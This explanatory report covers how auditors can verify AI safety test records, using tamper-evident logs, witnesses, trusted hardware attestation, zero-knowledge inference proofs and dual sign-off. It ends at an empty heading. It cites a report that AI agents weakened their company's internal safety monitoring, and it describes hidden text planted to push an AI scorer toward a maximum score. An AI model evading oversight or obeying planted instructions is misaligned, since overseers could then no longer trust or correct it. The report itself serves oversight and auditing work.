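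A timestamp shows that a record existed by a certain time, but the record could be much older. Haber and Stornetta say that a timestamp is generally evidence only that nobody back-dated the document. Bayer and colleagues explain that a record must contain something nobody could have predicted earlier to show that it was made after a particular moment. An auditor could send the team a random number on Monday and require it in the test record. If the record has a timestamp from Tuesday, someone must have written it between the two. The team could still paste the new number onto an old transcript, so the test software should also use the number to set the model's random choices.

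Timestamps can also become less secure over time, which matters because the EU Code requires developers to keep some records for ten years. If someone finds a flaw in the signature method after six years, they may be able to forge old signatures. Bayer and colleagues suggest using a stronger method to timestamp the document together with its old certificate before the old method fails. The 1991 paper had suggested renewing only the certificate. They corrected this because a flaw in the hash function could let someone substitute a different document. Just's *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* later described a collusion attack on the 1991 scheme. Because even experienced cryptographers made these mistakes, an AI company should use established software rather than design its own scheme.

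### Witnesses

An operator can keep two versions of a log and show them to different people. The invented developer might show its board a log with all five March runs and show an outside auditor a log with only the run that passed. Both versions could grow for years with valid proofs, and the board and auditor wouldn't notice unless they compared tree heads. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but leave the solution outside their standard, so readers have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

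Crosby and Wallach recommend that anyone who adds an entry immediately send the resulting tree head to several auditors, who compare the tree heads they receive. Alternatively, the operator can publish each tree head where everyone will see the same one. At least one auditor must be honest. If the operator knows that nobody will check a particular tree head, it can tamper with the entries behind it without risk of being caught.

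Newer systems use witnesses, which are independent parties that countersign tree heads. A witness signs a new head only after checking that it is consistent with the heads the witness signed before, according to Transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network*. According to the *tlog cosignature* specification, readers can require a minimum number of these signatures, called a quorum, before they trust an inclusion proof.

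The size of the quorum determines how many witnesses would have to cheat for a developer to get two conflicting logs approved. With five witnesses and a quorum of three, any two quorums share at least one member, so the developer needs one dishonest witness. With a quorum of four, any two quorums share at least three members, so the developer needs three. However, the larger quorum also means that the log is held up if two witnesses go offline.

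A developer that chooses its own witnesses may choose friendly ones. Haber and Stornetta proposed letting a document's hash select them from a large pool. If half the pool is corrupt and each document needs 40 witnesses, a forger would have to try about a trillion (2^40) documents to find one whose witnesses were all corrupt. AI companies don't have such a pool, but they could let a regulator or the board's audit committee choose the witnesses.

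Witnesses see only tree heads and proofs, so a developer can't reasonably refuse them on the grounds that its prompts are secret. Witnesses are especially useful when the same company writes the entries and runs the log, as an AI developer probably would. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, points out that newer transparency logs work this way and have stronger protection against split views, whereas Certificate Transparency separates the companies that issue certificates from those that run the logs.

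How often witnesses sign also matters. If they sign once a day, a team can run the refusal test five times between signatures, log only the best result, and still get a valid signature. The log should therefore record the start of each run, and witnesses should countersign the new head before the first answers come back.

### Write-once storage

US stockbrokers faced a similar problem long before AI developers did. They used to have to store electronic records in a format that nobody could rewrite or erase, known as write once, read many. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) explains that, since January 2023, a broker may instead use an ordinary system if it keeps a complete, time-stamped trail of every change and deletion, identifies the person responsible where applicable, and lets the broker recreate the original record.

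Unlike a hash, write-once storage preserves the original record, so an auditor can read the 941 in the March record instead of learning only that something has changed. Schneier and Kelsey point out that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion, and that preventing it takes hardware such as a write-once disc or a paper printout.

However, an outsider has to trust the equipment and the people who run it. A developer could replace the whole storage device with a new one holding forty freshly written records. The SEC's alternative requires even more trust, because the broker's own software keeps the trail and the SEC's guide mentions no requirement for outside witnesses. An AI developer would do best to keep the records on write-once storage and also give the tree heads to outsiders. Records would then be hard to destroy, and an outsider could detect a replacement.

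### False entries

A log can pass all these checks and still contain false results. Whoever holds the signing key can sign a score of 960 for a test that nobody ran, and witnesses will still countersign the tree head because they check only that the old entries are unchanged. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* distinguishes checks on the operator's behaviour from checks on whether the entries are safe to rely on, and warns that people often do some of these checks and assume they have verified everything.

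The best remedy is for the test software to write each result to the log automatically, before anyone has seen it. Haber and Stornetta describe a telephone switch that can't connect a call without information from the previous one, so making the call also creates the record. The refusal test could work similarly if the software couldn't start a run without a new log entry and sent each answer to the log as it arrived. An auditor would then have to find out who can change the software, and should still rescore some of the answers.

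The safety team also shouldn't control the signing key. For example, the security department could run a signing service that accepts entries only from the test machines. This would stop one team from inventing results on its own, but senior managers could still have both departments do it together. Giving the key to an outside party would make forgery harder, though that party could still sign false results that the company sent it.

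A valid credential may not show who acted. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a figure that 45.6% of organisations run AI agents on shared API keys, the codes that programs use to identify themselves to each other. If ten agents share one key, an auditor can't tell which of them changed a file. Each agent, test machine and person therefore needs a separate credential.

### Missing entries

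Hashes and signatures protect only the entries that reach the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposed logging system for AI agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. The recorder is meant to protect the events it receives, and someone else has to make sure it receives all of them.

Certificate Transparency is designed so that browsers reject certificates that are not in a log. An attacker would therefore have to log a fraudulent certificate to make it useful, and the website's owner could then find it. Safety testing lacks this advantage, because a developer can protect its reputation by keeping a failed test run out of the log. If customers and regulators refused to accept any safety score without an inclusion proof, the developer would have to log the run that passed but could still leave out any that failed.

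Auditors can use sequence numbers to find missing runs if the right system assigns them. If the log numbers entries as they arrive, deleting entry 18 leaves a gap between 17 and 19, but a run that never reached the log leaves no gap. The software that allocates processors should therefore number each run when it starts, so that a run without a logged result also leaves a gap. The auditor still has to reconcile the log with records that the safety team doesn't write.

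*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses an invented firm, similar to a law firm, to show why independent records matter. The firm states that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window, and the mail gateway recorded the delivery. But the authorisation server, which should hold the approval, has none. If the server's log is complete, the email contradicts the firm's claim. An auditor who relied on the agent's log alone would find the confirmation and might stop there. Signing and chaining that log's entries would not reveal the missing approval. For another email, a storage migration destroyed the server's log for the relevant hour, so nobody can determine whether a person approved it.

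Zhao proposes three possible verdicts for such a claim: supported, contradicted or undecidable. They need different amounts of evidence. Suppose the claim is that the invented developer tested every release. An auditor can contradict it by showing that one release was untested, even if half the other records are missing. To support it, the auditor needs a complete list of releases and a record for each. If the records of three releases have disappeared, the auditor should return a verdict of "undecidable" and name the missing records.

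### Use in AI so far

Most of the recent proposals for AI concern agents in use, not the safety tests that developers run before release. *Right to History* (2026) applies the methods of Certificate Transparency to agents' actions on a computer, and states that it is the first to do so at the operating-system level. *Agent Flight Recorder* publishes summaries of its log on a blockchain, a shared ledger that serves much the same purpose as Surety's newspaper notice.

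*aiAuthZ* addresses the conflict between keeping evidence and deleting private data. The system can erase an old entry's content but keep its hash and the recorded decision, so the chain remains valid. An AI developer could use this to delete sensitive conversations without leaving unexplained gaps. But an auditor couldn't rescore the erased answers, so the developer should keep the transcripts of important safety tests until the audit ends.

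*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) contains the proposal closest to the refusal test. For each grant application an AI model evaluates, the system would create a signed and timestamped record linking the application, the model, the scoring rubric and the result. A safety test could use the same format with prompts in place of applications. The design relies on a trusted execution environment, which the next section covers. Bicakci says such a record can show which model and rubric produced a score, but not that the score was fair or correct.

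The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes auditability among its ten principles for managing AI agents. Under this principle, authorised parties should be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, during its work and afterwards. Developers should record the agent's inputs, the tools it used, its outputs and, more ambitiously, the plans it rejected. The organisations that deploy agents should protect the logs and make tampering evident. The accompanying guidance doesn't prescribe a Merkle tree or outside witnesses, so a company could claim to follow the principle with a log it can rewrite.

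Legal requirements are similarly general. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, but Zhao notes that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. The duty applies from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. A draft from the IETF, which sets internet standards, goes further by requiring tamper-evident audit records for AI agents, but it has no legal force.

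Documented use of these logs is limited. The Singapore Consensus cites Alibaba Cloud, which uses tamper-evident logging for operations on its agents' identities, such as creating or changing a credential. This logging covers a small part of what agents do and none of the safety testing discussed here. No leading AI developer appears to have publicly documented an externally witnessed log of its safety tests.

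The computing required is unlikely to be the reason. In 2009, Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events per second on a single processor core, so it could have logged all 40,000 answers from the invented developer's forty tests in about 23 seconds. Giving up control of the records is harder. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring, which is a good reason to keep a log outside the control of the system it records.

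## Can hardware or mathematics prove which model was tested?

To compare a model's hash with the one in the test record, an auditor needs to open the model file. A hospital that buys access to the invented developer's model can't do that, and neither can most regulators. They read that the model refused 96% of 1,000 harmful prompts, then send their own requests to a server they can't inspect. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a model card, a developer's description of its model, gives no cryptographic guarantee that the model in use is the one described.

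A dishonest developer could serve customers a cheaper model than the one tested to save money, or test a more expensive model than the one it serves to raise the score. Even an honest developer has good reasons to keep its files private. Outsiders therefore need proof, without seeing the weights or prompts, that a stated test ran on a stated model and that customers now get the same model.

### Remote attestation, step by step

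A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that runs code in isolation and can sign a statement of which code it ran. It encrypts its memory, so even the machine's owner should not be able to see or change what happens inside. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) compares it to a small, encrypted computer inside a computer.

Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check what a TEE is running. The details vary between manufacturers, but the process goes roughly like this:

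1. The checker sends a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The TEE starts, and the processor hashes the software as it loads. These hashes are the measurements.
3. The TEE creates a new pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the TEE can decrypt it with the secret one.
4. The processor signs the measurements, the random number and the public key. Its signing key belongs to the chip, and software can't extract it.
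5. The checker confirms that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, that the random number is the right one, and that the measurements match the approved software.
6. If everything matches, the checker encrypts any secret files with the public key and sends them to the TEE.

The random number stops the machine's owner from replaying an attestation from a day when the right software was running. But a matching measurement is of little use unless somebody has read the code behind it, so the code has to be open to inspection, with build instructions that let others reproduce the same hash.

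### Attestable Audits

Schnabl and colleagues use remote attestation to run a test between parties who don't trust each other. Suppose the invented developer has a secret model, and an outside auditor has 1,000 secret prompts and a scoring program that a regulator has agreed to. Both check the TEE's attestation, then send the TEE their encrypted files. The TEE decrypts the files, hashes the model and the test, and runs the test in a sandbox, which isolates untrusted code from the rest of the system. It then publishes one overall result, such as 960 refusals out of 1,000, in a public log with a signed statement linking the result to the two hashes, and shuts down.

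The published pseudocode signs only the two hashes, although the text says the signed statement also covers the result. Implementers should follow the text, because otherwise someone could attach a better score to a genuine signature.

Releasing only one result protects the developer, since the auditor's program runs beside the weights and could copy them out if its output were unlimited. However, the auditor can't read the transcripts, so nobody would notice blank answers counted as refusals unless the auditor had planned to check for them.

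In a separate stage for serving customers, a new TEE fetches the signed statement from the log, and the developer loads its model into the TEE. If the model's hash differs from the audited one, the TEE shuts down. If the hashes match, the customer sends an encrypted prompt and receives the answer with a signed record linking the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result. A customer who gets a harmful answer can use this record to show a regulator that it came from the audited model.

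The developer and the auditor don't have to trust each other or the owner of the computers, but everyone has to trust the maker of the trusted execution environment (TEE), which was Amazon Web Services in the prototype. The parties could repeat the audit on several makers' hardware and each decide which attestation to believe. This would make a false result harder to pass off, but one broken TEE would be enough to leak the weights or the prompts.

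The protocol doesn't defend against someone who blocks messages, so a result might never reach the log. But the TEE also publishes an attestation when it starts, so an auditor can compare the number of starts with the number of results.

### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues tested the protocol on a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, each compressed to 4 bits. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered summaries, multiple-choice questions and toxic conversations. For comparison, they ran the compressed model on the same number of processor cores without a TEE, and an uncompressed version on a GPU, the kind of chip that normally runs AI models.

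| | TEE | Same cores, no TEE | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Similarity of summaries to the reference | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The paper says the TEE run costs 21.7 times as much as the GPU run, but its own prices give about 48 times, and 21.7 matches the run without a TEE. Most of the overhead comes from using an ordinary processor instead of a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on GPUs with built-in TEEs to reduce it to perhaps 5 times.

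Time is a bigger problem than money at these prices. If each answer takes 500 tokens, the 1,000-prompt refusal test would cost about $29 but take more than three days, compared with about 41 minutes on the GPU, and this model is very small by current standards.

The compression matters more for the audit's conclusion. Because large models don't fit in the TEE, the protocol lets a developer have a compressed copy audited and serve the original. The TEE can do the compression itself and sign a statement that one file came from the other. This proves the copy's origin but not that it behaves like the original. The toxicity rates are close, at 12 toxic answers out of 500 against 13, but a sample of that size could easily miss a real difference of one percentage point, which is larger than the gap between a pass at 95% and a fail at 94.1% for the invented developer.

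### A similar design for grant applications

Bicakci adapts this approach for a public agency that uses an AI model to help score grant applications. The agency keeps the model and the scoring rubric secret so that applicants can't tailor their writing to them. A rejected applicant may still want proof that the agency used the declared rubric on the document they sent.

The design has five layers. Software outside the TEE hashes the original application, removes hidden text and other invisible content, and hashes the cleaned version. The TEE then starts, and its measurements cover the model, the rubric, the standing instructions and the software. The model scores the cleaned application inside the TEE. Before anything leaves the TEE, it signs a bundle of the hashes, the score and an independent timestamp. The bundle then goes into an append-only log. A human panel makes the funding decision.

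An auditor compares the measurements with a public manifest, a signed list of approved versions that the agency published when it adopted the policy. If the agency used last year's rubric, the measurements won't match. Bicakci warns of a conflict of interest if the agency also maintains the manifest, and would prefer an independent body to hold it. An AI developer that maintains its own list of approved versions has the same conflict, because it could add a new scoring rule the night before a test.

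An applicant might hide white text telling the model to give the maximum score. The cleaning step deals with this danger, which Attestable Audits doesn't face in the same form. The software records anything suspicious it finds, so an auditor can see what it removed. AI safety tests have a similar weakness when one model scores another's answers, because an answer could contain text that sways the scorer.

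This design produces a bundle for each application, whereas Attestable Audits releases one result for the whole test. For the refusal test, an auditor could use such bundles to check individual answers, but would need permission to see them. Bicakci describes an architecture but provides no prototype or measured costs.

### Checking a calculation without repeating it

Zero-knowledge proofs can replace the trusted chip with mathematics. As Potts (2026) explains in *Magnetar brings faster, simpler, quantum-ready zero-knowledge proofs*, such a proof can verify the result of a computation without rerunning it or exposing sensitive data. Checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it.

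Language models spend much of their time multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a developer says that table A times table B equals table C:

| | Row 1 | Row 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| B | 2, 0 | 1, 5 |
| C, as the developer reports it | 4, 11 | 10, 20 |

The 11 should be a 10. To test C, the checker picks two random numbers, say 3 and 2, and multiplies B by them, which gives 6 and 13. Multiplying A by those gives 32 and 70. If C were correct, multiplying it by 3 and 2 would give the same pair. It gives 34 and 70, so C is wrong.

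The check saves no work with tables this small, but with 1,000 rows and columns, the full multiplication takes a billion individual multiplications and the check takes three million. The developer must commit to C before learning the random numbers, or it could invent a false table that passes. Practical systems often get the random numbers by hashing what the developer has already committed to, so neither side has to wait for the other.

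In this example the checker sees all of A, which in a language model would be the weights. With a zero-knowledge proof, the checker needs only a fingerprint of the weights, called a commitment. Cryptographers call a proof of this kind a zkSNARK if it is short and needs no back-and-forth with the checker.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zk-SNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) was an early proposal to use zero-knowledge proofs for AI tests. Schnabl and colleagues chose hardware instead because such proofs were orders of magnitude slower. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, citing work from 2024, still reported that the best proofs were thousands of times slower than running the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026)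 called the extra computation prohibitive.

The computing time required has since fallen quickly, although the published figures are hard to compare. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a company blog post, cites a 2025 paper that needed 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter model on one processor core. A newer commercial product called Attestable, unrelated to Attestable Audits, reports 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one Nvidia H100 GPU. The hardware and models differ, so the ratio of the two speeds doesn't measure progress. As of mid-August, outsiders could not rerun the product's benchmark.

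### FlashProve

The clearest advance is FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released with academic and industry collaborators in November 2026. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) says FlashProve is meant to let a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, the 400-billion-parameter model that Meta had advertised using a different version's LMArena score.

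The provider spends about 39 minutes computing a commitment to the weights, which covers roughly 16 million requests. After the model has answered, the provider generates a proof for each request. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that one H100 handles about 110 tokens per second. A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. An earlier system needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

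Much of the speed comes from Maverick's design, which uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, so the prover does work only for those. The prover also handles many requests together. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports a time of about 224 seconds for a batch of 24 requests, while a single request runs at only 17 tokens per second.

Generating a proof still takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model. No company will do this for every customer, but the refusal test has only 1,000 prompts. If each prompt and its answer fit within 1,024 tokens, one H100 could generate all the proofs in about 2.6 hours, for about $8 at a rental price of $3 an hour. The proofs would take up about 19 gigabytes.

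A provider could also generate proofs for a sample of the answers it gives customers. If a regulator chose one answer in a thousand at random after the model had produced them, the proofs would add 7% to 9% to the provider's computing. As with test records, 299 valid proofs would rule out a substitution rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, as long as the regulator counted a missing proof as a failure.

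FlashProve has some important gaps for an auditor:

- A commitment identifies a set of weights but not the model's name or history. A provider could commit to the cheap model from the start and prove every answer honestly. The evaluator who ran the safety test must therefore get proofs under the same commitment that customers later see.
- The provider could generate several answers to a prompt and prove only the best one. If the borderline model with its 94% refusal rate gets a second try whenever it fails, and the tries are independent, it will refuse about 996 prompts out of 1,000. The auditor has to fix the random choices in advance.
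- Requests can't exceed 1,024 tokens. This is enough for a short refusal test but far too little for tests in which a model works for hours on a cyberattack.

The software also needs auditing. Claude helped build it, and Claude's choices can be hard to audit, so the team had a computer check proofs of the main security guarantees in Lean, a language for formal mathematics. But Pogorelec reports that Anthropic won't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system, so someone has to compare them by hand. Two programs for checking proofs, a fast one and a slow reference version covered by the Lean proofs, agreed on every test proof.

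### Judging a model by its answers

A customer without proofs can still compare a model's answers with those of the model an evaluator tested. The simplest way is to repeat the refusal test. Two runs of the same model rarely differ by more than 17 refusals, so a customer could treat a difference of 18 or more as a possible sign of a different model.

This test raises a false alarm about one time in twenty, so a customer who runs it every week would wrongly accuse an honest provider two or three times a year. If the provider had swapped in a model with a 94% refusal rate, the test would miss it about 40% of the time. With 10,000 prompts, the same test would almost always catch the swap. Comparing the full wording of the answers would reveal more than counting refusals.

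But a provider can recognise 10,000 requests for help with crimes as a test and send them to the right model. Anthropic says judging from output alone is unreliable, even with high-quality responses. The method is better at catching a careless provider, such as a reseller that quietly compresses a model, than one trying to deceive an auditor.

If the provider cooperates, a checker can get much better evidence without a full cryptographic proof. With *TOPLOC*, the provider records small fingerprints of the model's internal calculations as the model generates text. A checker with the same model can then verify them using a fraction of the original computing resources. In its developers' own tests, the method detected changes to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision with no false positives or false negatives, across several types of GPU. The number of trials was limited, so the true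 error rate may not be zero, and a dishonest provider may try tricks that the developers didn't. Because the checker needs the model's weights, the method suits open models that many companies serve. A developer with a secret model would have to let a trusted auditor run the check on its premises.

Another option is to rerun a sample of logged requests and compare the answers. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that rerunning the same model may produce different words. Adding the same numbers in a different order on a GPU can change the result slightly, and in some models small differences affect which parts of the model handle a token. At the workshop, Roy Rinberg, who also worked on FlashProve, presented a prototype that deals with this problem.

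### Broken chips and oversized models

Researchers have broken TEEs several times. Schnabl and colleagues cite published attacks that extracted secrets from patterns in encrypted memory, disrupted protected programs with malicious interrupts, or gave a processor false information about where its data was stored. Manufacturers can respond with updates, and because the measurements cover the chip's firmware, a checker can then reject attestations from versions with known flaws. This doesn't protect against undisclosed flaws. Old results also remain in doubt, because a flaw found in 2028 might already have let someone forge an attestation in 2026.

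According to the FAR.AI summary, TEEs typically offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. An AI developer that runs the test in its own data centre has full physical access to the machines, which makes attacks easier. Renting the machines from a cloud company removes that access, but if the cloud company also makes the TEE, as Amazon did in the prototype, everyone has to trust it both as the maker of the TEE and as the operator of the machines.

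Attestations from chips inside the building being checked are probably not enough for the most demanding cases, such as governments checking each other's AI projects or the highest assurance level that Brundage and colleagues propose. The workshop discussed adding sensors that measure a data centre's power use from outside the chips. Their readings are too coarse to identify a model, but they are harder to fake and less likely to leak secrets. FlashProve avoids the problem by using mathematical proofs, which don't require the checker to trust any chip maker.

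Model size is a problem for both approaches. The weights of the most powerful models take up several terabytes, according to the FAR.AI summary, while an H100 holds 80 gigabytes. The summary describes current TEEs as typically unsuitable for running such models at scale. FlashProve avoids the memory limit by streaming the weights through the GPU in pieces, but it has been demonstrated on only one large model, whose design suits this method.

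None of these methods can correct for a bad test. A TEE would still sign the 96% score of a model that answers most prompts about chemical weapons, and a zero-knowledge proof of every answer would still be valid.

### Who uses these methods?

AI companies have shown more interest in trusted hardware for privacy than for safety claims. Bicakci notes that Microsoft offers a service that runs language models inside TEEs, with a public list of approved models and software. Anthropic has published research with the security firm Pattern Labs on confidential inference, which would let its servers prove that they can be trusted with users' data and would help protect its weights from theft. Both could be a basis for attested safety tests, but neither verifies a published test score. It is unclear whether any leading developer has used a TEE to do that.

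FlashProve is further from use. Anthropic had publicly committed to building a prototype of provable inference and has now built one, but Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*, reports that there are no plans to deploy it at Anthropic or any other AI company.

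## What does a second signature add?

Even with proof that the right model was tested, somebody has to decide whether to release it. The invented developer requires two named officers to approve the release by signing, a rule known as dual sign-off. One officer may catch a mistake that the other missed, and a dishonest officer needs an accomplice, but both benefits depend on what the officers do before they sign.

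Companies use two people in several ways:

- Separation of duties splits a task so that nobody can complete it alone. For example, the engineer who runs the refusal test can't also put the model on the servers. Neither person has to check the other's work.
- Maker and checker, a term from banking, means that one person prepares an item and another reviews it before it takes effect.
- The two-person rule requires two people to act together, like the two officers who must each turn a key to launch a missile. A developer might use it for copying model weights.
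- In joint certification, two officers sign the same statement and each answers for it personally.

The developer's rule doesn't specify which of these it requires. If one officer reads the results and the other signs because the first did, the release has had only one review.

### The arithmetic of following

Suppose each officer catches 80% of the serious faults in a test file, such as a missing run or the wrong model version. If they work independently, the second officer misses 20% of the faults that the first missed, so 4% of all serious faults (0.2 × 0.2) get past both.

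Now suppose the second officer copies the first officer's decision half the time. The second officer lets through all of the faults the first missed when copying and 20% of them when checking independently, which averages 60%. Together they miss 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of all faults, three times the 4% they would miss if the second officer always checked independently.

Adding signatures barely helps if the later signers all follow the first for the same reason, such as a launch date. In the half of cases where this happens, the release has only one real reviewer, however many people sign, and those cases alone let through 10% of all faults. A third officer would reduce the total share of faults missed from 12% to 10.4%, whereas making the second officer independent would reduce it to 4%. A company should therefore make its second signer independent before adding a third.

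A second signature can even let more faults through. If each officer checks less carefully because the other is also checking, and catches only 55% of faults, together they miss 0.45 × 0.45, or just over 20%, which is slightly more than one careful officer would miss alone.

Two honest, diligent officers can also miss the same problem if they both rely on a summary that leaves out the failed runs. One of them should check the job logs instead.

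### What happens when two nurses check a drug

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before giving them to a patient, which has let researchers study whether double-checking works. *Double checking the administration of medicines* (Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, 2012), a review of 16 articles, describes a randomised trial in which errors fell from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 medications. This 29% reduction is useful, but a second reviewer who independently caught 80% of errors would reduce them far more.

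A later review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020), found 13 studies and rated three as good quality. One of the three found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association, and one measured only how often nurses followed the double-checking rule. Across the studies that reported it, nurses followed the rule for 52% to 97% of doses.

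*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives a likely reason for the weak results. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital, where the rules required a double-check for 3,563 of them. The nurses made an independent check for only 36 of these 3,563 doses, or 1%. For 92.5%, one nurse told the other something that could influence the check, such as the dose she had calculated. Required double-checks had no significant association with errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21).

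Errors were less likely when nurses double-checked voluntarily (odds ratio 0.71). Nurses may take voluntary checks more seriously, or careful nurses may volunteer more often. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show much about their effect.

Nurses check drugs many times a shift, while the invented developer's officers sign about forty times a year and have more time for each file. But a safety lead who asks an officer, "we got 96%, can you sign?" is sharing the result before the officer checks it, as most of those nurses did with their second checker.

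### Locks that need two people

A company can enforce a two-signature rule in its software. On code-hosting sites such as GitHub, a team can block a change until a set number of reviewers approve it, and the author's own approval doesn't count. A deployment system could similarly block a model until two different officers have approved it with digital signatures. Each signature should cover the hashes of the model and the test record, so that retraining the model invalidates the approval.

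If one administrator holds the key that authorises releases, that person can still release a model alone. The company can split the key using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7. The software draws a line that starts at height 7 and rises by 3 with each step, so it reaches 10, 13 and 16 after one, two and three steps. It gives each of three officers one of these points. Any two officers can draw the line through their points and find that it starts at 7. An officer who knows only that the line reaches 10 after one step learns nothing about the key, because a line through that point could start at any height. Real systems apply the same idea with much larger numbers and a different kind of arithmetic.

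With three officers, a release doesn't have to wait for one who is travelling. However, the computer that puts the key back together briefly holds all of it and could keep a copy. Newer methods called threshold signatures avoid this by having each officer produce part of the signature without assembling the key.

AI companies describe requirements for a second person's approval mainly for access to model weights. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists multi-party approval among its protections for unreleased weights. In October 2024, Anthropic published non-binding plans under which staff would get only temporary access to weights, after responding to a prompt on a hardware device, giving a justification and getting an employee's approval. These controls make theft harder, but they don't stop an executive from releasing a model too early.

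An auditor can test a release lock by trying to get past it. On a copy of the deployment system, the auditor submits a release with one signature, another with two signatures from the same person's accounts, and a third whose model changed after the officers signed. The system should reject all three. The auditor also needs a list of everyone who can change the lock's settings or use an emergency override, and a record of each time someone did.

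Auditors will find it harder to test whether the officers reviewed the files at all. Access logs help a little, since an officer who approves a 300-page file 40 seconds after opening it has not read it. Planted faults give better evidence. Suppose both officers review 50 practice files, each with one fault, and the first officer misses ten. A second officer who reviews independently and catches 80% of faults should find about eight of those ten. If that officer instead copies the first officer's decision half the time, the expected number falls to about four. Ten faults is a small sample, and officers who suspect a drill will be unusually careful, so the auditor should treat a good result with some caution.

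### Who signs at OpenAI and Anthropic

All twelve company policies compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* address accountability. But the category covers any intention to set up internal or external oversight, so it doesn't show who can stop a release. OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents are more specific, and differ a lot from each other.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes all final decisions, including whether to deploy a model and whether to accept the remaining risk. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation, but release does not require its sign-off. Leadership can decide without the group, which, in the framework's words, "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Leadership also appoints the group's members for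 one-year terms and can reappoint them, which gives members who want to stay a reason to avoid conflict with leadership.

OpenAI commits to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. But the framework's decision rules don't require a separate record of members who disagreed. If the group votes five to two and records one recommendation, a later auditor may never learn that two members disagreed.

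The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI (2025) said in an update for the Paris AI summit that the committee can also delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved, but the directors have to know about a concern before they can use this power. These rules may soon change, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

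OpenAI has proposed a much stricter process for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) continues. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a colleague then writes a dissent report, looking for holes in the safety argument and independently estimating the risk, and that the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the argument, and each of them can veto the run.

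Internal oversight bodies, such as the board's committee, should also be able to see the safety argument, and auditors should get enough access to verify it. OpenAI says it is still implementing these guidelines. It is odd that the head of safety could stop a training run while the safety group can only advise on a release, when the public first gets access to the model.

Anthropic comes closer to dual sign-off. Under the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, both review and approve each Risk Report. Together they decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any development or deployment plans that depend on it can go ahead. The policy doesn't specify what happens if they disagree, or who can remove the officer. The officer will probably feel some pressure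 to agree with the chief executive.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the decision, the report and the internal feedback on it only after approval. This is still better than a bare recommendation, because directors can see what staff objected to. However, they must explicitly approve the decision themselves if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models.

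Risk Reports come out every three to six months, not with each release. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving "relevant" deployment decisions, but the procedure requiring both approvals applies to the reports. An auditor would therefore have to ask who approved a model released between two reports. The policy commits Anthropic to a third-party review, about once a year, of whether it followed its main procedures, and the reviewer could ask then.

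Anthropic also shares the unredacted reports with at least 200 employees. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the board gets quarterly updates on these complaints, substantiated or not. An engineer who knows that four test runs are missing could be more useful than another executive's signature.

### Does personal liability help?

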